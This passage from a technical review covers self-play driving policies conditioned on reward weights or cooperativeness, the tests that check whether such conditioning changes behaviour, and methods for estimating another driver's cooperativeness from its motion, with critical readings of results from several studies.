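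### Drivers who count on others to cooperate

Sisask et al. at the University of Tartu used GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes and 32 vehicles in each 200 m square. They trained two networks of around 600,000 parameters, about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. One is a Transformer in which FiLM adjusts the representation of every nearby object according to the driver's reward weights.

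To check that the weights changed behaviour, they recorded events from the last tenth of the Transformer's training. Pairs of drivers who both had a collision penalty below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one such driver was involved in 49% of collisions, although about 19% of pairs included one. If one driver had a low penalty, the other's penalty made little difference, so a careful driver could not fully make up for a careless one. Another weight set a driver's preferred position in the lane, and the cars' positions followed it closely except near the road edge.

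The drivers therefore varied as intended, but the policy did poorly on benchmarks. On the main set of routes in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, the Transformer scored 29 out of 100 and GIGAFLOW scored 93. In Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. Sisask et al. attribute part of the gap to the policy relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and to its mistakes at traffic lights and stop signs.

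Recordings of the failures support this in part. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle while another was approaching. Both braked, neither backed up, and the car stayed there. Of 56 Waymax failures the team examined, 11% began when the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In another 14%, the car hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it or come from the side. Copies of the policy would probably have made room in some of these cases. In the team's junction test, described earlier, two copies approached each other without colliding.

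GIGAFLOW's impaired drivers may explain why it suffers less from this fault, since all the moving vehicles in the Tartu simulator are working copies of the policy. But the Transformer also had only 57 years of simulated driving, less than 1% of GIGAFLOW's, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. Self-play can also produce driving conventions that are "effective but alien" (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*). Varying the reward weights doesn't remove this risk, as in the earlier narrow-street example.

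The Tartu team also found that some values are better hidden from the policy. They multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 without giving the policy that factor. Without this variation, the policy steered so badly in CARLA that it made no meaningful progress. A driver's reward weights have to be an input if the designer wants to choose them later. The designer cannot choose how the car physically responds, so hiding the factor forces the policy to cope with different responses.

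### What conditioning costs

A policy that must drive in many styles has more to learn than a policy with one style. Marvi and colleagues tried to measure the resulting loss of performance, which they call the "diversity tax".

They trained several policies on recorded Waymo scenes with 32 cars each, where copies of one policy drove all the cars. Each policy trained for 1.5 billion steps, about nine hours on one GPU, and they repeated each run with four random seeds. The GIGAFLOW-style version received three reward weights, for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, concatenated with its other inputs. They then tested the policies on 10,000 new Waymo scenes and, without further training, on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, where a policy drove one car and the others replayed recorded paths. The scores are the percentage of drivers who reached their goal without a collision.

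| Policy | Extra input | Waymo | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | none | 99.29 | 97.97 | 78.03 |
| GIGAFLOW-style | three reward weights | 94.70 | 91.82 | 69.44 |
| Skill discovery | one of five skill numbers | 98.36 | 97.16 | 75.00 |
| Variable randomness | how random to be | 98.33 | 95.67 | 76.92 |
| Marvi and colleagues' method | role | 99.41 | 99.12 | 82.39 |

The scores do not quite fit their definition. The paper also reports that 1.92% of the unconditioned drivers collided on Waymo scenes, so no more than 98.08% can have reached the goal without a collision. The paper must count collisions differently for the two figures. The GIGAFLOW-style policy did worse on the other measures too: 4.60% of its drivers collided and 4.30% left the road, against 1.92% and 0.87% for the unconditioned policy.

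The comparison is a reasonable test of how much conditioning lowers performance when training is short, since the simulator and the amount of training were the same. It is not a fair test of GIGAFLOW itself, which trained for over a trillion steps, more than 600 times as many. In a GIGAFLOW test where an obstruction forced several lanes into one, cars could not merge across several lanes after a billion training steps, and they all succeeded reliably only after 100 billion. A policy with many styles to learn is probably hurt most by a short run, so the drop at full scale could be much smaller than 4.6 points, but these results are not enough to determine its size.

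The test setting is also a problem. Marvi and colleagues say they tested every conditioned policy in its "neutral" setting, meaning with no reward for causing uncertainty. But the GIGAFLOW-style policy has no such reward, and they do not report which three weights they used for it. A low collision weight would by itself cause more crashes, so some of the gap may come from the choice of weights.

The paper's own method shows that conditioning need not take much computation. In training, half the cars have a role input of 0 and just drive. The other half have a role input between 0 and 0.5 and earn an extra reward for increasing the uncertainty in the network's outputs for the three nearest cars. To measure this uncertainty, the program runs the network five times with random parts switched off and checks how much the outputs disagree. In the tests, every car the policy controls has a role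 input of 0. The conditioned policy beats the unconditioned one by only 0.12 points on Waymo scenes, little more than the spread between training runs, but by 1.15 points on nuPlan and 4.36 on Argoverse 2.

Two features of the method probably limit the loss in driving performance. Half the drivers train with a role input of 0, the value used in testing, whereas a policy with continuously varying weights almost never trains with the exact combination of weights it will use. When only a quarter of the drivers had this input, the Waymo score fell to 99.04% and varied much more between runs. The method also trains the policy on plain driving for 750 million steps before adding the extra reward, and without those steps the score was 98.84%. Like Hu and colleagues' curriculum, this gives the policy basic driving skills before the drivers begin to differ.

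A designer could use both features for cooperativeness. Some simulated drivers could always have the value planned for the real vehicle, while the others cover the whole range. The range could also start narrow and widen once the policy drives well.

### Signs that conditioning has failed

**The input has no effect.** If drivers at 0 and 0.5 behave alike, the network is not using the value. This can happen because the value barely changes which action earns the most, as with Sisask et al.'s road-edge penalty above 0.25, or because training has not separated its effect from that of hundreds of other inputs. To prevent this, Marvi and colleagues add a training objective that makes part of the network predict the driver's role from the hidden layers. This keeps information about the role in the network but does not force the choice of action to depend on that information. They did not test the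 method without this objective, so its benefit is unknown.

**Extreme values stop producing sensible driving.** Some recklessness at the ends of the range is intended, as with GIGAFLOW's drivers who go against the traffic. The problem is confused driving, such as a very cooperative driver who never moves even when nobody is waiting. With several weights, a combination can be extreme even if each weight is within its training range. Sisask et al. set every reward weight to its maximum in their benchmark tests. In training, the simulator draws the penalties for collisions, road edges, red lights and discomfort independently, so all four fall in the top tenth of their ranges for only one driver in 10,000. The benchmarks therefore tested the policy on a combination of weights it had rarely trained on, which may explain some of its poor results.

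Training one policy for a range of values can lower its average performance. A designer can detect this only by comparing it with an unconditioned policy trained on the same budget, and has to decide which average matters. For the vehicle's own policy, it is performance at the value the vehicle will use. For simulated traffic, it is performance across the whole range, because the other cars will use values from all of it. Marvi and colleagues' headline scores cover only the neutral setting, so they do not show how well the policy drives in its other role. In the examples they illustrate, the same policy avoids collisions when the role input is 0 and collides when it is 0.5.

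## Testing whether the number changes behaviour as intended

To test whether a policy uses its driver type, researchers have to vary that number and see what changes. A high success rate is not enough evidence, since a network that ignores the number may still drive well. Researchers also have to test how the resulting drivers cope with each other and with drivers trained in other ways.

### Changing one driver and nothing else

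Hu and colleagues used a scene with one car on the ramp and one on the main lane, both due at the merge point at nearly the same time. They raised the ramp driver's type from −2 to 2 and kept everything else constant. The average merge time increased with the type. More cooperative drivers also braked for longer, but the braking time stopped increasing past a threshold. They attribute this to the policy having learned not to hold up traffic.

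A limit of this kind makes sense, because nobody gains from more waiting once the main-lane car has passed. But it also means that all types above the threshold behave almost identically. If the threshold were 1, this would apply to a quarter of drivers drawn uniformly between −2 and 2.

An autonomous car on a ramp needs to practise with main-lane drivers who differ in how readily they yield. The test varied only the ramp driver, so it gives no evidence that main-lane drivers differ in this way. Merge time is also an ambiguous measure, since a ramp driver may merge late because they let the main-lane car through or because they drove slowly. To tell these apart, a researcher has to record which car went first and how much time the main-lane car saved.

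On the narrow street, Killing and colleagues kept the parked cars in the same places, let one policy drive both cars, and changed only the two cooperativeness values $c$. Drivers with higher values pulled over earlier. Two uncooperative drivers each kept going in the hope that the other would give way, which Killing and colleagues concede might make human passengers unhappy. Two very cooperative drivers hesitated because neither minded who went first. These single examples show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often.

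### Comparing the policy with simpler drivers

For a broader test, Hu and colleagues generated 100 random merges, in each of which the method under test controlled one randomly chosen car. They compared IDAS, their trained policy, with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) alone and with the hand-written rule that also follows a car on the other road.

| Method | Successful merges | Merges with no penalty for any car | Average speed in penalty-free merges |
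|---|---|---|---|
| IDAS | 100 | 95 | 17.51 m/s |
| Hand-written rule with IDM | 94 | 57 | 14.45 m/s |
| IDM alone | 80 | 12 | 17.01 m/s |

A car that uses only the IDM never reacts to traffic on the other road, yet it merged 80 times because the other cars made room. In most of these merges, at least one car received a penalty. The IDM car's high average speed comes from only the 12 merges in which no car lost any reward.

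As in the comparisons described earlier, the IDAS policy drove all the other cars. Hu and colleagues reasonably wanted the surrounding drivers to behave in more varied ways than a simple model would, but this choice favours their own method. Rerunning the merges with the hand-written rule driving those cars would have shown how large the advantage is. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

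The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the driver type in particular. Testing that would have required a version of IDAS trained without that input, but the two reduced versions that Hu and colleagues trained left out parts of the training schedule.

### Pairing every value with every other value

Killing and colleagues objected that earlier work, including Hu and colleagues', had not checked how a policy performs when the *other* driver's setting changes. They gave each car on the narrow street six possible values of $c$, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and ran all 36 pairings from the same 1,000 starting positions.

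With Killing and colleagues' best policy, a driver with $c = 0.3$ got through 99.5% of the time, whatever the oncoming driver's value of $c$. That figure is probably a little high, because they chose both the policy and the value of 0.3 after seeing the results, apparently on the same starting positions. The test streets were also mostly the easier ones, with six parked cars along a kerb 80% of the time. In the hardest stage of training, half the draws gave seven or eight parked cars, which leaves fewer gaps to pull into.

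To compare methods more fairly, they averaged over many policies, taking every hundredth one between training epochs 1,500 and 2,500 from three separate runs.

| Method | Performance (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: pull over when the other car is within 90 m | 89.10 | none |
| Rule: head for the furthest reachable gap | 96.40 | none |
| Deep Q-learning | 97.30 | 6.31 |
| Soft Q-learning | 97.11 | 5.74 |
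| Full method without the curriculum | 98.36 | 6.45 |
| Full method, in self-play | 99.09 | 5.53 |
| Full method, against policies from other training runs | 99.05 | 3.06 |

Deep Q-learning estimates the value of each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre with the highest value. Soft Q-learning adds the bonus for unpredictable choices, and the full method also adds the critic that receives the other driver's type. The rules have no cooperativeness setting, so they have no spread across settings.

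Killing and colleagues define performance and spread only by marks on a plot of success rate against the driver's own $c$, with one curve for each value of the oncoming driver's $c$. Performance appears to be the success rate at the best value of the driver's own $c$, and spread the difference between the best and worst results at the extreme pairings. For example, if a very uncooperative driver got through 99.5% of the time against a cooperative driver and 94% against another uncooperative one, the spread would be 5.5 percentage points.

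On that reading, the full method fails less than a third as often as soft Q-learning (0.91% against 2.89%), but it barely narrows the spread between pairings. Most of the improvement is in encounters that were already fairly safe, and the difficult pairings remain several percentage points worse.

Some spread is natural when the variable works, since two drivers who both insist on going first should have more trouble than a mixed pair. A spread of zero could mean that the policy is very robust or that it ignores $c$. Travel times help distinguish the two, because a working variable should make cooperative drivers slower. Killing and colleagues found that travel times rose with cooperativeness. All of these results come from simulation, and Carnegie Mellon University, where they did the work, says the algorithm has not driven a real vehicle.

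### Policies from other training runs

The last row of the table comes from the test, described earlier, that paired each policy with policies from other random seeds. The spread fell from 5.53 to 3.06 points, which Killing and colleagues attribute to partners compensating for each other's weaknesses. But if they averaged each result over several partners before measuring the spread, the averaging itself may have caused some of the fall.

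Researchers who study cooperative games call a test between random seeds of the same method *cross-play*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used it to fill a grid with the scores of every pair of separately trained policies, and describes it as a cheap proxy for whether a method might work with human partners. If $J_{ij}$ is the score when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$, and there are $S$ policies, then

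$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij} .$$

The first term is the average score with a copy, and the second is the average score with a stranger. A large gap means that partners rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training run. Killing and colleagues' two averages differ by 0.04 points.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies trained from other random seeds are a fair stand-in for policies someone else programmed. They wrote 22 versions of one training program, differing in details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They dropped half of the versions because these never learned the game well enough. Among the rest, partners from the same version averaged 4.89 and partners from different versions averaged 4.85,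 a difference well within the margin of error.

That supports using seeds, within limits. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, Yokai, and one method, Other-Play, which is designed to stop partners from settling on arbitrary conventions. Killing and colleagues' method has no such safeguard. Wolski and colleagues' versions also all followed the same method for the same goal, unlike the other drivers on a real street.

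*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a self-play driving policy kept its advantage both in cross-play between seeds and in *log replay*, where the other cars follow recorded human paths. Log replay tests the policy without its familiar partners, but it cannot test negotiation, because the replayed cars cannot respond to the policy by giving way.

### Eight kinds of traffic

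Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built a benchmark called BehaviorBench to see how well a policy copes with traffic unlike its training partners. It has 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings that they chose for heavy interaction, and 1,000 that they drew at random. The policy drives one car, and one of eight kinds of traffic fills the rest of the road:

- cars that follow the IDM;
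- a self-play policy with one fixed reward;
- SMART, a network that learned to imitate recorded human drivers;
- log replay;
- a reward-conditioned network in its aggressive, normal or cautious setting, which makes three kinds;
- a mixture of those three settings.

A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping.

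The conditioned network receives ten numbers, including a speed limit and a collision penalty. The aggressive driver has a speed limit of 45 m/s and a collision penalty of 0.3, while the cautious driver has a limit of 10 m/s and a penalty of 3. As in the other recent systems, none of the ten numbers concerns another car's progress.

Some of the cautious drivers in Distelzweig and colleagues' tests look generous, such as one that reversed at a junction to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path. But in both sets of scenes, all five driving methods they tested scored worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. They attribute the rule-based planner's lower scores to yielding cars that block the road. In one scene, a cautious car stayed at the entrance to a junction throughout, although the human driver in the recording had gone straight in. The car gave up its own progress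 without helping the car behind it.

Distelzweig and colleagues also ran a modern version of the single-change test. In the 1,000 interactive scenes with IDM traffic, they started from the normal driver, changed one setting at a time, and measured the behaviour that setting is supposed to control.

| Setting | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 20 to 10 m/s | Mean speed | 8.95 m/s | 6.72 m/s |
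| Collision penalty | 3 to 0.3 | Collisions at fault | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Minimum time to collision | 3 s to 0 | Collisions at fault | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Comfort penalty | 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations per scene | 0.62 | 5.12 |
| Lane-centre weight | 0.02 to 0 | Distance from lane centre | 0.421 m | 0.468 m |
| Lane-alignment weight | 0.013 to 0.00025 | Share of time out of line with the lane | 0.100 | 0.099 |

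Cutting the lane-alignment weight fifty-fold had no visible effect, probably because the other rewards already keep the car in line. Listing a weight among the network's inputs therefore doesn't show that it affects behaviour. When the collision penalty was changed, there were about 12 extra collisions in 1,000 scenes, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Settings also have side effects. Halving the speed limit raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per scene, probably because the car braked more often to stay within the limit.

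Unfamiliar traffic made a much larger difference than any of these settings. In the interactive scenes, a self-play policy with a fixed reward caused a collision 0.5% of the time when the same kind of policy drove the other cars. The rate was 4.0% among IDM cars, 4.6% among SMART cars and between 3.6% and 5.1% among the conditioned drivers. It reached 21.2% in log replay, partly because replayed cars do not react. Over 100 billion training steps, the collision rate among IDM cars stayed roughly ten times the self-play rate and did not steadily improve.

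Killing and colleagues did not run this kind of test, so we cannot infer from their small cross-play gap how their policy would perform among drivers that learned differently.

### Repairing failures by changing style

*CounterPlay* (2026) uses BehaviorBench to test a policy whose reward weights vary during training. The researchers began with a conditioned policy trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. The same network also controls the aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, so in half of the eight kinds of traffic the policy drives among copies of itself with different reward weights.

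A test that counts only crashes would miss runs in which a vehicle gets stuck. In the interactive scenes, this policy caused a collision in only 3.8% of runs but ran out of time in 23.1%. It often kept waiting for a gap, the same freezing that affects planners in dense merges. Sisask et al. found a similar weakness on the CARLA routes, where their Transformer collided about as rarely as GIGAFLOW but got stuck in 17% of scenarios.

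The CounterPlay method applies the replay procedure described earlier to these failures:

1. The program uses the critic's estimates to choose how far before the failure to restart.
2. It retries the encounter with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. It keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other car has a new or earlier accident as a result.
4. It repeats the successful retry with fresh random draws to check that the success was not luck.
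5. It trains the policy, at its normal setting, to copy what the successful style did.

This took 1 billion further steps. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary self-play for the same number of steps. The scores are for the interactive scenes, with the policy at its normal setting.

| Traffic | Starting policy | More self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 48.95 | 50.92 | 59.73 |
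| Self-play policy with fixed reward | 66.84 | 65.27 | 73.53 |
| SMART | 59.00 | 56.82 | 65.53 |
| Log replay | 55.68 | 53.53 | 63.51 |
| Conditioned, aggressive | 68.48 | 69.47 | 76.44 |
| Conditioned, normal | 60.64 | 61.93 | 70.22 |
| Conditioned, cautious | 49.39 | 51.00 | 56.65 |
| Conditioned, mixture | 59.29 | 60.58 | 67.30 |

CounterPlay outperforms more self-play by an average of 8.9 points in the four kinds of traffic outside the conditioned family and 6.9 points within it. The researchers conclude that their method copes better with unfamiliar drivers. They add that self-play, even with varied rewards, exposes a policy only to copies of itself.

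The scores support the point about self-play better than the claim about the method. Measured against the starting policy, CounterPlay gained about as much outside the family (8.0 points) as within it (8.2). Extra self-play, however, raised scores by an average of 1.3 points within the family and lowered them by 1.0 outside it, as we would expect if the policy were adapting ever more closely to its own copies. In the random scenes, though, extra self-play gained 2.1 points outside the family and only 0.7 within it. Varied reward weights may have removed much of the problem that Distelzweig and colleagues found with a fixed reward, and what remains seems to depend on the scenes.

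The same study shows that further training can weaken the differences in behaviour that a driver-type input is supposed to produce. Changing the starting policy's input from normal to aggressive raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 and its rate of at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%. As a control, the researchers then trained a policy at the normal setting to imitate the aggressive one, with no search for failures. Afterwards the two settings scored almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.2. Researchers therefore need to repeat the single-change test after each round of training.

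### Results that would show a driver type is not working

- Raising one driver's value in a saved encounter changes neither who goes first nor how long that driver waits.
- The driver waits longer, but no other road user saves any time. The number then controls slowness, not cooperativeness.
- A higher value makes a driver yield more in some scenes and less in others, for instance when the driver is on the main lane instead of the ramp.
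- The effect is no larger than the difference between repeated runs at the same value.
- In the grid of pairings, both success rates and travel times are the same whatever the driver's own value.
- The differences between values appear among copies of the policy and disappear among IDM cars or imitated human drivers.
- A vehicle that trained among many driver types does no better in unfamiliar traffic than one that trained among identical drivers.

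## Estimating another driver's cooperativeness from its motion

An autonomous vehicle has to infer another driver's type from how their car moves. Most methods predict how drivers of different types would have moved and compare those predictions with what the car did.

### Updating a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over another driver's hidden type. Bouton and colleagues reduce it to one number per driver, $\theta$, which is the probability that the driver is fully cooperative ($c = 1$ in their Cooperative IDM) and not fully uncooperative ($c = 0$). Every half second, the ramp car updates $\theta$ for each nearby driver:

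1. It starts from the last observed positions and speeds and computes where the driver's car would be now, and how fast it would be going, if $c = 1$. It then does the same for $c = 0$.
2. It computes how probable the new observation is under each prediction. Call these probabilities $L_1$ and $L_0$.
3. It combines them with the old belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\theta' = \frac{L_1\,\theta}{L_1\,\theta + L_0\,(1-\theta)} .$$

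Dividing $\theta'$ by $1-\theta'$ gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

$$\frac{\theta'}{1-\theta'} = \frac{L_1}{L_0} \times \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} .$$

The odds that the driver is cooperative are therefore multiplied at each step by the ratio of the two probabilities. Bouton and colleagues assume that the true position is normally distributed around the predicted one with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 m. If the cooperative prediction is $x_1$, the uncooperative one $x_0$ and the observed position $x$, the ratio is

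$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(x-x_0)^2 - (x-x_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the belief is 0.5, the two predictions are 1 m apart, and the car is exactly where a cooperative driver would be. The likelihood ratio is $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and the belief rises to about 0.62. It reaches 0.73 after a second such step and 0.95 after six steps, or three seconds. If the car is halfway between the predictions, the ratio is 1 and the belief does not change.

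The update treats speed in the same way, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Over half a second, speed gives much more evidence than position. In the earlier IDM example, a driver doing 5 m/s brakes at 2.2 m/s² if it responds to a ramp car 5 m ahead, and otherwise holds its speed. After half a second, the two predictions differ by 1.1 m/s in speed but only 0.27 m in position. If the driver brakes, the belief rises from 0.5 to about 0.65, and nearly all of that rise comes from the speed.

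### Why the filter needs noise

Simulated Cooperative IDM drivers are deterministic, so without the added noise, one observation would match one prediction exactly and rule out the other, and the belief would jump to 0 or 1. A wrong jump would be permanent, because a probability of 0 stays at 0 when multiplied by any ratio. If a driver first ignored the ramp car and then yielded, the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

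The assumed size of the noise determines how quickly the ramp car's belief that the other driver is cooperative changes. If the two predictions are 1 m apart and the other car's position matches the cooperative one, a standard deviation of 0.5 m raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.88 in one step, while a standard deviation of 2 m raises it only to 0.53. A value that is too small produces false confidence, and one that is too large can leave the ramp car undecided until it reaches the end of the ramp.

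### What a two-valued belief loses

The drivers in this simulation have cooperation levels anywhere between 0 and 1, but the filter includes only the two extremes. The driver with $c = 0.6$ from the earlier example ignores a ramp car one second ahead until 2.5 seconds from the merge point, then yields. If the ramp car starts watching when this driver is 4 seconds from the merge point, it observes three steps of uncooperative behaviour. If each step counts as much as in the 1 m example, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Three steps of yielding then bring it back to 0.5, about 1 second before the driver would have reached the merge point at its original speed.

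At that moment the ramp car has good evidence about this driver, because the ratio of the two arrival times was 0.6 when the driver began to brake. A filter that allowed every value of $c$ would have settled near 0.6. The two-valued filter instead returns 0.5, the same value it returns for a driver it has no observations of, so the policy cannot distinguish a driver who yields late from a new one.

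### Whether the belief helps the car to merge

Bouton and colleagues trained three policies for the ramp car. One received only positions and speeds, one also received the belief about each nearby driver's cooperation level, and one received the true levels. Each policy attempted 1,000 merges in dense traffic. The policy with only positions and speeds collided in 2% of them, and the other two in about 0.6%. The policy with the belief took about as long to merge as the one with the true levels.

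Chance variation in the test scenes is unlikely to explain the gap between roughly 20 and 6 collisions. But Bouton and colleagues do not report training each policy more than once, so some of the gap may come from a lucky or unlucky training run. The test also made cooperativeness easier to estimate than it would be with human drivers, because the filter makes its predictions with the same formula that moves the simulated drivers. Its only error in the test comes from treating cooperativeness as two-valued, whereas with human drivers its predictions would also be wrong.

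The tree-search planners described earlier, which each assumed one cooperation level for all drivers, collided far more often than the trained policy that also lacked information about drivers' types. The trained policies froze much less often than any of the planners and were nearly as quick as the planner that assumed every driver yields.

Bouton and colleagues suggest that the network learned to infer cooperation levels in its hidden layers, but that can be only part of the explanation. The network has no memory, and its inputs do not include the other cars' accelerations, so it can respond only to current gaps and speeds. It cannot track a driver's behaviour over several seconds or even detect that a car is braking. Because it was trained with drivers of every kind, it may instead have learned to enter gaps that are safe whoever is behind them, whereas the planners used a wrong assumption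 about every driver.

### Estimating several parameters at once

A *particle filter* can estimate a continuous driver type, such as cooperativeness, or several parameters together. It keeps thousands of guesses about the driver, called particles, each a full set of parameter values. At every step it simulates the driver with each particle, gives more weight to particles whose simulated motion closely matches the car's observed motion, and samples a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

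*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* applies this to the Cooperative IDM, with a continuous cooperation level. It also replaces the fixed 1 m of noise with a value learned for each driver, which represents how erratically they behave. In the paper's highway experiment, filtering 5 seconds of driving by 20 cars took 30 seconds on an eight-core processor, so it would have to run at least six times faster to keep up with traffic.

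In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) studied how much such estimates help an automated car. Their simulated car had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 m. The other drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL, the lane-change rule with the politeness factor, and differed in eight parameters. A run counted as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s.

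A planner that assumed every driver was average usually reached its target lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another planner treated the differences between drivers as new random noise at every step, so it could not learn about a driver by watching, and it reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. Compared with these two, a planner that kept a belief over each driver's parameters typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

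When all eight driver parameters rose and fell together, one "aggressiveness" value per driver was enough, and even simple planners did nearly as well as one that knew every driver's parameters. In that population, a car can estimate how polite a driver is from their speed or following distance, long before the driver has a chance to be polite. When the parameters were independent, speed and following distance gave no information about politeness, and planners that used only the average estimate did clearly worse. Whether a vehicle can judge cooperativeness from a driver's general style therefore depends on how closely these traits are linked in real drivers, which a simulation cannot show.

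### Finding the angle that explains a path

Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's SVO angle by the same kind of comparison, but their predictions come from a game instead of a driving rule. Each driver in the game chooses the plan that scores highest on the SVO formula. The rewards in that formula come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward that would explain recorded driving.

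Each driver's best plan depends on the other's, so Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. They write down the mathematical conditions that every driver's best plan must satisfy and solve them all together, because repeatedly revising one driver's plan at a time could take too long.

To estimate an angle, the program solves this game for several candidate angles and gets a predicted path for each. It might predict that an egoistic driver carries straight on and a prosocial driver slows down. An angle's likelihood falls as its predicted path gets further from the actual one, following the same bell curve as in the belief filter. The autonomous vehicle then uses the most likely angle to predict the next few seconds and plan its own move.

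Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic, recorded in NGSIM, a US government traffic dataset. They measured error as the squared distance between predicted and actual positions, relative to a baseline in which each car treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Baseline without interaction | 1.0 |
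| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Game, angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The game by itself helps little, and most of the gain comes from the angles. The 25% reduction is in squared error, and the typical error in distance falls by about 13%. The rewards and the test merges both come from NGSIM, so the result may not carry over to other roads.

The "best fixed angle" is chosen separately for each interaction as the value that fits it best, so a car on the road could not know it in advance. The continuous estimate still beat it, which is some evidence against the idea that a driver has one type for a whole episode. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the main-lane driver looks egoistic at 2 seconds, prosocial at 5 seconds, when dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again once the other car has merged.

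People's values do not change as fast as the estimated angle does, as the stable scores on Murphy and colleagues' slider measure suggest. The angle probably describes what the driver is doing at that moment, which is closer to intention than to type. It may also reflect errors elsewhere in the model, such as a wrong guess about the hidden goals that Tian and colleagues warn about. For example, a driver who slows down to look for an exit leaves a gap, and a model built on the assumption that the driver wants to go fast would overestimate the driver's cooperativeness.

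### Angles that swing within one merge

Later work estimates the angle more often. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) also uses inverse reinforcement learning to compute a probability distribution over a driver's SVO from 3 seconds of the car's motion. It updates the distribution with each new stretch of motion, as the belief filter does. A diffusion model then predicts the next 5 seconds from the car's past motion, the estimated angle and the autonomous vehicle's own plan.

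To measure the value of the estimate, they replaced it with the same fixed angle for every driver. These are the errors on NGSIM:

| SVO given to the predictor | Average error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everybody | 0.33 m | 0.80 m |
| 45° for everybody | 0.31 m | 0.78 m |
| 90° for everybody | 0.36 m | 0.89 m |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.71 m |

Estimating the angle, rather than using the best fixed value, reduces the prediction error by 3 cm on average and by 7 cm at the end of the predicted path. These measures normally count only the best of several predicted paths, and a vehicle cannot know in advance which one that is. The root mean square error after 5 seconds, a stricter measure, is 2.85 m for the full method and 3.33 m for the strongest competing method.

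The estimates are hard to interpret as cooperativeness. In one NGSIM merge, a car doing about 16 m/s stands in for the autonomous vehicle and moves into a lane where another car is doing about 7 m/s. The slower driver's estimated angle starts near 0 degrees, climbs to about 135 degrees, and falls to about 22 degrees after the merge. Zhou and colleagues call the peak strong altruism. But in the SVO formula, 90 degrees is altruism, and at 135 degrees the weight on the driver's own reward is negative, so the driver would be trying to make their own trip worse.

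The paper also gives two different starting distributions for the angle. One runs from 0 to 90 degrees, which would rule out an estimate of 135 degrees, and the other covers the whole circle. The swing in the estimate conflicts with the paper's assumption that SVO stays constant during short interactions. The slower car did little except keep going slowly, as it would have in a queue. The estimate can still improve predictions, because a summary of a car's recent behaviour can be useful even if it doesn't measure cooperativeness.

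Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, treat the changing SVO angle as a property of the encounter. Their 96 participants played 3,456 rounds of a game in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, each adjusting their speed to cross a junction. Players earned points for crossing first, lost points for changing speed, and lost a lot of points for colliding. The researchers computed both players' SVO angles at every moment and added them.

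In the smoothest rounds the sum quickly settled at about 90 degrees, with one player pressing on and the other giving way. In rounds that ended in a collision it stayed below 90 degrees, because both players were trying to go first. A sum above 90 degrees meant both were holding back. The sum indicates well whether two people have settled who goes first, but it is a less good guide to how cooperative each of them is. Two drivers at a constant 45 degrees also add up to 90, and that pairing hesitated on Killing and colleagues' narrow street.

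### No evidence without interaction

A driver's motion reveals cooperativeness only if the driver can do something that affects someone else. Suppose a main-lane driver can brake at a rate $a$, which costs the driver $a^2/2$ and benefits the ramp car by $ka$. The number $k$ measures how much the braking helps. A driver with SVO angle $\varphi$ maximises

$$-\cos\varphi\,\frac{a^2}{2} + \sin\varphi\; k a ,$$

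and the best choice is $a = k\tan\varphi$. An observer can therefore recover $\tan\varphi$ by dividing the observed braking by $k$, which also divides any measurement error by $k$.

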